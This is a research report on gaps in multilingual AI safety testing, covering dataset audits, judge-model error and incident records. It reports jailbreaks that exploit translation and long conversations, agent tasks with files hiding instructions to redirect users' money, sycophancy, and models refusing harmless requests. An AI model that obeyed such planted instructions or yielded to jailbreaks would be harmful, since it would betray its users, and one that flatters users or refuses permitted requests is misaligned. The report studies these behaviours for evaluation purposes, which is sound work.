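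A shortage of digital text is also a poor explanation for the high scores of Akan and Ewe, which have far fewer speakers than Hausa. Their translations may be better, or the scorer, a language model, may be worse at spotting mistakes in these languages. No native speaker of Akan or Ewe checked its scores.

### How far annotators agree

Someone has to decide whether each item is harmful, and two native speakers may disagree. Researchers often report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

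kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort posts into "harmful" and "harmless", and would agree on half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Only six of the 25 slices in the audit have a published figure for how well annotators agreed in the slice's language. The two Hausa figures are 0.75 and 0.66, and the French figure is about 0.47 on a similar scale. Two of the three Swahili figures are about 0.55, and the third is 0.13. In the simplified example, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that the annotators agreed on 87.5% of posts, and a kappa of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on 56.5%, which is barely better than guessing.

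Some of the difference may come from how agreement was measured. Both Hausa figures use a version of kappa that assumes random labels would be spread evenly across the categories. This version tends to give higher values when most posts belong in one category. A fairer comparison is within AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive posts in African languages, where agreement was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili.

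The lowest kappa comes from one of the more careful projects, XTREMESPEECH, which employed local fact-checkers to label Kenyan posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which were designed for comparing several countries and may not match distinctions that Kenyans make. That is plausible, but the posts may also have been ambiguous or the instructions unclear, and a low kappa is consistent with all three explanations.

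Agreement can be higher for languages with fewer resources. Mustafa and Wu cite a project on hate speech in English and three Indian languages. Agreement was highest for Bodo, which had the fewest resources, at 0.63, compared with 0.37 for English.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to measure agreement between annotators, because it requires more than one person to read the same abuse. HOC, a collection of offensive posts in Hausa, omits this measurement to limit that exposure, so nobody knows how reliable its labels are. This dilemma is hardest in languages with few available annotators, because the same people would have to do the extra reading.

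### Reused tweets and missing files

Four of the ten Swahili slices draw on the same pool of tweets, so the ten contain much less independent material than ten separate datasets would. Two of the four are PolitiKweli and AfriSenti, a collection labelled for positive and negative sentiment. The third, the Swahili part of AfriHate, combines negative tweets from AfriSenti with tweets from PolitiKweli and a Kenyan hate-speech collection. The fourth, a dataset of political hate speech, merges the same three sources into 101,014 items.

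The published sizes of the four slices add up to about 131,000 items, but many are the same tweets with different labels. A model that does well on two of these datasets has therefore not passed two independent tests. AfriSenti is also an awkward source for hate speech because offensive content was removed during collection.

Because different teams labelled the same tweets under different schemes, researchers could compare the labels to see how much judgments of harm depend on the available categories.

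Reuse is less obvious in French, where several datasets contain translations from the same pool of English prompts. Their results may look like independent confirmation even though they partly come from the same questions.

For Hausa, the more common problem is that the data are missing. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release has only 300 because two parts have not been uploaded. The NaijaOffens repository lists 17,150 annotated tweets, but the folder that should contain them does not exist. HOC is available only on request and has no stated licence, and none of the three versions of its paper gives its size. A developer who reads only the papers would count all three datasets as covering Hausa.

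### Global harms, local harms and imported categories

Aya Red-teaming is the audit's source of native French data on self-harm and sexual content. To build it, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts in nine categories and label each as global or local. A global harm is one that people everywhere would recognise, such as helping someone make a bomb. A local harm depends on a particular culture, history or language, like the insult in Persian.

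About a third of the 7,419 prompts are labeled local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers chose what to write about, and many initially misused the labels, according to a note in their instructions, so the low Arabic share does not show that Arabic speakers face fewer local harms. The instructions also count a question about using marijuana as local because many countries allow it, so the label can mark a difference in law as well as in language.

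Training a model on local examples can also reduce its harmful answers to global prompts. In one of the experiments, training only on local examples reduced harmful answers by 71% on local prompts and 78% on global prompts, compared with 59% and 66% when training only on global examples. The advantage was much smaller with a second training method, and both experiments used one fairly small model and six of the languages.

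Unlike some of the Hausa datasets, Aya Red-teaming is available at its full size. Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets* page lists 7,420 prompts, which matches the paper's total after rounding, and 813 of them are in French. The audit gives "about 900" for French, which is the paper's approximate figure for every language. The auditors warn others against relying on collection-wide numbers like this, but they used one here.

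Aya's writers could choose their own examples, but the list of harm categories was fixed in advance. In datasets built by translation, both the categories and the examples come from English. Mustafa and Wu describe how the developers of CultureGuard, a training set for guardian models, changed details in English items but kept the original types of harm. For example, they replaced American Social Security numbers with Aadhaar, the Indian identity number. This makes a prompt about identity theft more realistic in India, but changing details cannot add a harm that was missing from the English list.

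Local lists of harms can be quite different. IndoSafety, a dataset for Indonesian languages, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 subcategories of harm for each country it covers, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

Another approach is to have people from different countries test models themselves. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for the media and digital industries, describes a challenge in which participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, in both English and a regional language. The participants knew their own cultures, but the organisers had chosen the subject, so a challenge like this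 would not reveal gaps related to self-harm or fraud.

### How the audit compares with broader reviews

Two broader reviews support the audit's main concern, though they count datasets rather than check every slice. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages in the datasets they reviewed. Chinese appeared most often, in 22 datasets, followed by French in 19. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced group, while 8% included one from the least-resourced group. The datasets were also difficult to combine because they named and defined harms so differently, and one study had 44 categories.

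Mustafa and Wu examined 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focused mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that tested general abilities. So researchers have already organised native speakers to build tests in many of these languages, but less often for safety. Alisar Mustafa mentored the team that wrote the audit, so this review is not fully independent of it.

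The reviews differ on how much native material exists, partly because they include different studies. Mustafa and Wu classify eight of their 37 benchmarks as fully native, two as fully translated, two as fully synthetic and 25 as mixtures. They included single-language benchmarks because these often have native authors. Krasnodębska and colleagues say they left out papers about only one language, although ten of the datasets they counted cover just one. If they excluded many other single-language papers, their review could overstate how dominant translation is.

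Existing summaries can be wrong about individual languages too. MultiJail, an earlier benchmark, has 315 prompts in Swahili, but a table in the UbuntuGuard paper lists it as having no African language.

Classifying data as native is also difficult. To test their ratings, Mustafa and Wu separately scored 12 of the benchmarks. Their scores matched 51% of the time, and kappa was 0.43 overall but only 0.21 for how much of a benchmark was native. They then settled their disagreements by returning to the original papers and tightened their definitions. Raters in the audit answered a similar question about every slice, but each slice had only one rater, so there were no disagreements to show which answers were doubtful.

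## What safety tests in many languages find

In January 2026, a group of government AI institutes published the results of a safety test of two AI models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the size and sometimes the direction of the gap depended on the model and the type of harm.

### The institutes' test of chatbots

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports safety tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. The tests covered English, Cantonese, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Persian, Swahili and Telugu, a major language of southern India. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

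The institutes began with 699 English prompts from three existing datasets:

| Type of harm | Prompts | What an acceptable answer avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Giving in to attempts to override the model's instructions, for example to make it reveal a password |
| Privacy | 148 | Helping to expose private or sensitive information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Helping with plagiarism or other violations |
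| Violent crime | 100 | Enabling or encouraging violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Enabling crimes such as tax evasion or money laundering |

People and software translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, and native speakers checked the translations. Both people and a third AI model, the judge model, graded the answers. Where they disagreed, the human grade counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes do not say which model was which. In every language, the rate was above 80% for the first model and above 60% for the second, and within about 10–15% of the English result. Results in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of data, were also worse than in English, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the gap.

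The two models' averages differed by 11 points, about as much as the widest gaps between languages. In Swahili, the models differed by up to 31 points on a single type of harm. A Swahili speaker's safety could therefore depend heavily on which model she used.

Jailbreaking was the weakest area in every language, and intellectual property was the strongest in most. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Japan's team reported that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. South Korea's team examined 127 cases in which the Korean and English outcomes differed. In 98 of them, the attack succeeded only in Korean.

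On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, with English about 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 for the other. Some of this could be chance, since the best of several languages will tend to look good even if all are equally safe. But the French team found the same pattern, with both models doing 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy questions. On jailbreaking, the models did 8 to 10 points worse in French. The difference between French and English over all the prompts was only about 1%, which hid both gaps.

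### What the ten-language comparison leaves out

The Persian and Cantonese tests contained only 248 and 148 prompts, and neither included jailbreaking, the category in which models did worst, so their results are not comparable with an overall score for Japanese or Korean. Vij and colleagues say they may have left languages like these out of some headline figures.

The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. When asked questions in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half of the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. In one of the Japanese tests, 62% of the answers were in English. Someone who reads only Japanese couldn't use those answers, even if they were safe.

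Translation also changed what some questions were testing. The Cantonese annotator judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping with the request would not have been wrong there.

The published results come from a single run in each language, although the institutes repeated a few tests and found the results fairly consistent. Most languages had few annotators, and Persian had only one. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their own grades. Testing ran until February 2025, so the results describe models that are now old.

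### The later test of AI agents

In a later exercise, the institutes tested agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as email and file storage to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The institutes used the same languages as before, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to somebody else.

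One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed between 14% and 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the first agent. Neither agent's results showed a consistent pattern across languages and risks.

An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use the tools, so these low pass rates do not mean that most failures were dangerous. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not use the tools. Badly translated tools caused some failures in other languages, which made agents look less safe in those languages when the problem was broken software.

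The test was also too small to detect modest differences. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. Each agent attempted each task only once per language.

Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, translated the material into Swahili and graded the Swahili results. The remaining tasks came from existing public benchmarks. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and there is no record of Kenya running any models itself. Kenya could therefore influence the content of the test, but the records do not show that it could repeat the test on a newer model.

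Of the two judge models used this time, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The second judge's developer says the model supports only English.

In the earlier chatbot test, the judge's disagreement with human graders was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15%), while Swahili was among the four languages with 5% or less. A judge that does well in a language on one test may therefore do badly in it on another. Human graders could also see the judge's verdicts in the first test, which may have pulled them towards agreement, whereas the institutes kept those verdicts off the main grading sheet in the second.

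### How a weak judge model hides a gap

Most large tests rely on judge models, because paying people to read thousands of answers in many languages is expensive. A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it catches, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. Together with the true rate of unsafe answers, these determine the result that the test reports:

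observed unsafe rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part of the formula is the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second part is its false alarms. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages:

| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
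| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe answers caught | 90 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| Observed unsafe rate | 13.5% | 14% |

The model gives unsafe answers twice as often in the second language, but the reported gap is half a percentage point. Using more prompts would not help, because the judge would still miss half of the unsafe answers.

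Japan's part of the chatbot exercise shows that sensitivity can be this low in practice. Human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, they found 30 unacceptable answers in 400, and the judge caught 11. The judge raised no false alarms for either model. Without human graders, the institutes would have reported unacceptable rates of about 10% and 3%, instead of the 20% and 7.5% the graders found.

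The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it included a warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer, but the human grader thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. In a French test, a model declined to reveal a secret password, then added that it was not "Delta012", the actual password. The judge recorded that the model had kept the secret.

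Some of the judge's mistakes depended on how people express themselves in a language. Persian refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" can seem impolite, and the judge tended to miss a refusal unless it came at the start. A test that counts refusals with such a judge would make the model look more compliant in Persian than it is.

A judge's errors can also make a test show a gap between languages when there is none. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 10% in both English and another language, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 in both, but its specificity is 0.95 in English and 0.85 in the other language. The test will report unsafe rates of 13.5% and 22.5%, respectively. In the agent exercise, both judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so comparisons that relied on them could have overstated or understated the differences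 between languages.

If researchers know how accurate the judge is in each language, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second language in the table, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.2, or 20%. To make this correction, researchers first need people to grade a sample of answers in that language. If the sample contains only 30 unsafe answers and the judge catches 15, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and the corrected rate anywhere from about 15% to 32%.

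### Judges and filters in less-tested languages

*TukaBench* (2026) had three native speakers of each of six African languages grade the same 50 answers per model, then compared their majority verdicts with those of several judge models. Agreement between the speakers and the judge models was lowest in Amharic, even though it has more digital resources than several of the other languages. The researchers suggest that its Ge'ez script is a separate obstacle for judge models. But Amharic was the only language in the test with that script, so something else about the language could be responsible.

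*AfriGuard* (2026) also shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator. It measured how often models refused unsafe prompts in ten African languages. An existing evaluator gave low refusal rates in most of them, while the team's own evaluator gave higher ones. Part of the difference may be that the new evaluator could process longer answers without cutting off the end.

People can grade answers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin fairly consistently. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), agreement between the human graders (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 1 and was not generally lower in these languages than in English. The researchers credit clear guidelines.

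Safety filters can fail in a similar way to judges. They can also fail in a well-resourced language if the harm is local. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages in Taiwanese Mandarin. One harmful message spreads a local myth that eating shrimp with lemon produces arsenic, and its harmless counterpart debunks the myth. Other harmful messages imitate scams common in Taiwan, such as fake security notices from the shopping site Shopee.

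A filter trained for Taiwan scored 0.66 higher on scams than a leading general-purpose filter of the same size. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a filter catches more harmful messages and raises fewer false alarms. The general filter therefore scored at most 0.34. If it raised no false alarms, a score of 0.34 would mean it caught only about a fifth of the scams. Hsu and colleagues built both the test and the Taiwan filter around the same six types of harm, which probably favoured their filter. On English tests, their filter did slightly worse than the general one.

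### When a model looks safe because it does not understand

A model that does not understand a harmful request cannot give much help with it. In the Yoruba study, Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, the lowest rate of the six models tested, but the researchers found that it had almost completely failed to understand them. TukaBench's human graders also found fewer harmful answers in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, and its developers warn against reading this as evidence of better safeguards.

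When a model doesn't give a harmful answer, it may have refused the prompt or it may be confused, and refusal rates can help show which. In the Yoruba study, GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English prompts and 1% of the Yoruba ones, while three other models refused none of the Yoruba prompts.

Suppose a model is given 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in Yoruba. In English, it understands all of them and helps with 20. In Yoruba, it understands only 40 and helps with 12. Its harmful rate is 20% in English and 12% in Yoruba, so Yoruba looks safer, but the model helps with 30% of the Yoruba prompts it understands. If its Yoruba improved but its safeguards did not, it would give more harmful answers.

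Giving the tested model two fixed answers and calculating which one it assigns a higher probability can reduce this problem and avoids the need for a judge model. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test six fairly small open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users regardless of the facts. Each prompt expressed an opinion and was paired with one answer that endorsed it and another that disagreed or refused. The score for each answer was its average log-probability per token, where tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text. Averaging keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because of their length.

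All six models favoured the agreeable answer more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced ones. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points. It was no smaller for dangerous subjects. For a version of Qwen 2.5, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on topics such as illegal activity and drug use. Two models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, had almost no gap between well-resourced languages and a middle group that included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Shah and colleagues attribute this to targeted training, which would mean developers can close such gaps.

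The answers used in this method were translations, and a model may assign one a higher probability because it is worded more naturally, whatever it recommends. Two people per language checked the translations and agreed on 90% of their ratings, which limits this problem but does not rule it out. The result also shows only which of the given answers a model rates as more probable, and the model might have written something quite different if it had not been given set answers.

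### Refusing harmless requests

Safeguards can also fail by blocking reasonable requests. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix probably wants to avoid an accident, and a model that refuses or answers vaguely leaves that person less safe. In the institutes' chatbot test, one model was more cautious about intellectual property in Persian than in English and often refused harmless questions.

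Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure how much helpfulness people lose to safety training in each language. They compared each model with a copy altered so that it no longer refused requests. Both versions answered the same harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in the same language, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer. Directly comparing a model's English and Thai answers would not have isolated the effect of safety training, because the model might just be worse at Thai.

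The downside of safety in a language is the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins. Subtracting the English share gives the extra downside for that language's speakers. For example, if the altered copy won 50% of comparisons in English and 60% in Thai, the extra downside for Thai speakers would be 10 percentage points.

Yoon and colleagues tested four open models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with 300 questions in each language. Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and the gap was generally wider for languages with fewer resources. In many of them it also added less protection, so speakers got both weaker safeguards and less helpful answers. In Chinese, it added about as much protection as in English but still reduced helpfulness more in most of the models.

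A small loss of helpfulness was not always a good sign. In some languages, the model Qwen3 lost little helpfulness because its safeguards barely responded to harmful requests.

Refusals explained most of the extra loss of helpfulness on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the versions with and without safety training refused about equally often, but the safety-trained version gave fewer practical steps and covered less, which counting refusals would have missed. The study used a language model to judge the answers, and its standard for helpfulness might vary between languages. The study included no African languages, and the models it tested were not the most capable available even when it appeared.

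Mustafa and Wu recommend that benchmarks measure wrongly blocked requests as carefully as missed harms. Otherwise, a developer could improve a model's score in Hausa by making it refuse nearly everything in Hausa.

### Whether newer models have the same gap

In 2023, researchers found that translating a harmful request was often enough to get past a model's safeguards. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that translation alone mostly no longer worked, but that longer conversations still got past the safeguards, including in English.

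Other recent results suggest there is no longer a single pattern. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally poorly in both. The researchers suggest that developers used the earlier findings to fix their models, which would explain the improvement, but could not check this without access to the companies' training.

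For Korean, the gap can be reversed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,235 requests related to national security and public safety. Where a request mentioned particular places or institutions, the study varied the language and the country separately, so the same request could appear in English or Korean, about an American or a Korean facility. Professional translators made the changes without AI tools.

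Models generally gave less harmful information when the request was in Korean. The researchers had expected Korean settings to get past safeguards designed around American examples, but the effect of a Korean setting varied by model. When the researchers replaced elaborate attempts to bypass the safeguards with direct requests, the safety advantage of Korean requests shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

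This differs from the institutes' finding that jailbreaking worked better in Korean, but the two tests used different models and different kinds of attack. Far more data exists in Korean than in Hausa or Yoruba, so neither result is a good guide to how models behave in those two languages.

### What developers disclose by language

Developers could answer some of these questions for their own models by publishing safety results for each language. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports multilingual safety as one figure, a change of +0.1% from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also gives unjustified refusals as a single number.

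An average like this can hide a serious problem. Suppose a company tests a new model in 20 languages. The unsafe rate rises by 10 percentage points in one language and falls by half a point in each of the other 19. The average rises by only 0.025 points, which would round to zero in a published table. Mustafa and Wu found that multilingual benchmarks also often report such averages.

Other leading developers also describe their models' safety in general terms. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model has improved at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models. An overall improvement or decline could be larger, smaller or absent in any particular language.

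Information about training data can't substitute for safety tests. In a public summary for the EU, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of EU official languages and others from around the world. This suggests that the model was trained on a good deal of French, but it doesn't show how the model responds to a French speaker who mentions suicide.

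Some developers test performance in different languages separately from overall safety. OpenAI published an initial multilingual evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content according to a written policy. However, OpenAI evaluated the models as chatbots, although it recommends using them as classifiers. A company that wanted to use one to filter messages in Swahili would still need to test how well it does that.

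## How gaps in the evidence change safety priorities

Companies, insurers and policymakers use test scores and incident counts to decide which risks to reduce and which products to trust. A gap in the evidence can therefore affect people who never see a benchmark or a database.

### Who uses test scores and incident counts

According to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, companies that provide language models routinely cite benchmarks in a dozen or more languages as evidence that their models are safe for people who do not speak English. A buyer comparing models could draw very different conclusions from such scores. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, took harmlessness scores that an earlier study had published for four models in ten languages, and added each model's lowest score. Higher scores are safer:

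| Model | English | Average across languages | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

Vicuna came second on English alone. A buyer who cared about the average score would have chosen ChatGPT, and one who wanted no language to fall far behind would have chosen PaLM 2. Llama 2 had no scores in Arabic or Bengali, one of which was the language where ChatGPT and Vicuna did worst. All four models are now obsolete, but buyers of newer ones still have to choose whether to judge them by average or lowest score.

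*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) compares the AIID with the databases of accidents and near misses that American aviation agencies keep, which have helped shape safety rules. The hope is that the AIID will reveal recurring failures so that people can work out how to prevent them. One well-documented case may be enough to work out how to prevent a failure. Missing records do more damage when people try to decide which of two failures is more common, because that requires counts.

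Insurers may come to rely on incident counts too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an index that compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. It combines the AIID with disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, American data on child exploitation and notices filed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Public interest in AI can inflate the AIID's count, while the news can stop covering failures that become routine. According to the paper, under-reporting probably has the larger effect. An insurer would probably learn little from this index about the risks of an AI service in Nigeria.

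### How missing records can reverse a ranking

Suppose a funder is comparing two equally severe harms, and knows only how many records there are of each:

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that occurred | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recording probability | 20% | 1% |
| Records | 20 | 10 |

Harm B is ten times as common as harm A, but harm A has twice as many records. If a funder divides $3 million in proportion to the records, harm A gets $2 million, or $20,000 for each of its 100 cases, and harm B gets $1 million, or $1,000 for each of its 1,000 cases. Harm A gets 20 times as much per case because its cases are 20 times as likely to be recorded.

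According to Mengesha and colleagues, sudden, dramatic harms to well-off, vocal English speakers are likely to resemble harm A, especially in a regulated industry or a fashionable field.

An analyst who doesn't know the recording probabilities can still check how much they could matter. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski for bounding how much unreported incidents could change an observed pattern. In a simple version for the two harms above, each recording probability could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Harm A's 20 records could then represent 100 to 2,000 cases, and harm B's 10 records could represent 50 to 1,000. These ranges overlap, so an analyst can't tell from the records which harm is more common.

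If both probabilities were between 10% and 15%, there would be 133 to 200 cases of harm A and 67 to 100 of harm B, and the funder could trust the ranking. In general, the ranking is reliable only if the highest plausible recording probability divided by the lowest is smaller than the ratio between the recorded counts, which is two here. American coverage of disasters differed at least threefold between Europe and Africa, so a twofold difference in records between the two continents would be weak evidence of a difference in harm.

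### How a gap can sustain itself

When a language has few reports of harm, it is harder to argue for funding safety work in that language. Without funding, there are few safety tests and few people looking for harms, so reports are also scarce the next year.

This feedback loop can preserve a gap, widen it or even let it close. In an invented example, two regions have equal numbers of harms, but the records show 80 in region A and 20 in region B. A funder then spends $100,000 a year on finding more, dividing it in proportion to the previous year's records. Region B's future depends on what the money can buy:

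| What the money buys in each region | B's share of records at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every $1,000 finds one harm | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The first $10,000 pays for an office, then every $1,000 finds one harm | 20% | 12.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Finding twice as many harms costs four times as much | 20% | 33% | 41% | 46% |

The second row resembles work in a language where testers must first recruit annotators and build a dataset. The third resembles a place where many cases are already public and easy to find, as in Kosovo. Both situations probably exist, so a small initial grant could help a lot in some languages and very little in others.

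*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical half of the loop as a "reinforcing cycle". Models are trained on too little text in a language to represent it well, which limits what safety training can achieve, and poor benchmarks then make the resulting failures hard to detect. The paper cites a 2025 study in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Benchmarks designed around English cover almost no risks of this kind.

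*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* warns that safety patches may work as "English-only upgrades" for users in the Global South. If a developer learns of a failure from an English report and tests the fix only in English, it may consider the problem solved while Hausa speakers still encounter it.

The cycle that Lemofouet and colleagues describe does not include funding. Few reports plausibly lead to little funding, but this link is the least documented part of the loop.

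### Which languages safety researchers study

Yong and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of which languages safety researchers study. They examined nearly 300 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and kept the little over 200 that concerned the safety of language models. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language.

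The number of English-only papers exceeded the number of all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The whole field grew over that period, so the wider gap doesn't by itself show that the share of English-only papers rose. For example, 6 English-only papers against 1 other in 2020, and 100 against 17 in 2024, would produce the same differences with almost no change in the ratio. Yong and colleagues say that the proportional imbalance "remains", and that multilingual research is growing too.

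Languages such as Swahili and Telugu appeared mostly in studies that covered many languages, which left little room to examine any of them in depth. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. About half of the English-only papers never mentioned that they were about English, while all the remaining papers named the languages they studied.

Developers' own reports showed a similar gap. Of 24 highly ranked models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming.

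The survey's search method could bias the comparison either way. Yong and colleagues looked for "safe" or "safety" in abstracts, so they would have missed a paper on Hindi hate speech that used neither word. Much of the safety-related work in smaller languages concerns hate speech, so they may have undercounted work in those languages. But they chose these conferences because they considered them more linguistically diverse than other leading ones, so the rest of the field may be even more focused on English.

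The review by Lemofouet and colleagues began with about 1,500 papers and kept 50. The exclusions included duplicates, irrelevant papers and all work that dealt only with English, so the size of the reduction does not measure neglect. The review's list of benchmarks is more informative. It has several for South and South-East Asia but only three for African languages, one of which also tests whether answers about science are true. The list leaves out TukaBench and AfriGuard, so the African shortage is a little less severe than it suggests. The review covers only studies written in English, so it may have missed some local research.

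### Studies that inherit the databases' gaps

Gaps in incident databases can carry over into policy advice, even when the researchers who analyse the data know about the gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 child-related incidents, took 86% of its cases from the OECD's monitor. The researchers did not record the country of each incident, and they warn that their figures "should not be read as global".

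The researchers nevertheless use incident counts to justify three of their five policy priorities. They call, for example, for systems that alter images of real people to verify consent, because sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. That recommendation is reasonable whatever the databases have missed, since 447 cases are enough to show a serious problem. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the count cannot show that sexual images deserve more attention than, say, children's growing dependence on chatbots.

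*Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. It started with 9,001 incidents and excluded the three quarters that involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. After further exclusions, 1,901 remained, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of them. A case in which a Nigerian lender's chatbot harmed a customer would probably have been excluded even if a database had recorded it.

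Even a recorded harm can go unmentioned in a company's filings to investors. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. This is probably due more to the type of harm than to the country, since companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The researchers think companies report a harm to investors mainly when it could cost the company money.

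### Warnings about Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook's history in Myanmar shows that a company can receive clear warnings for years and still fail to act on them adequately. In 2012, about 1% of Myanmar's people used the internet. After the government opened the telephone market to competition in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Many people used no other website, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

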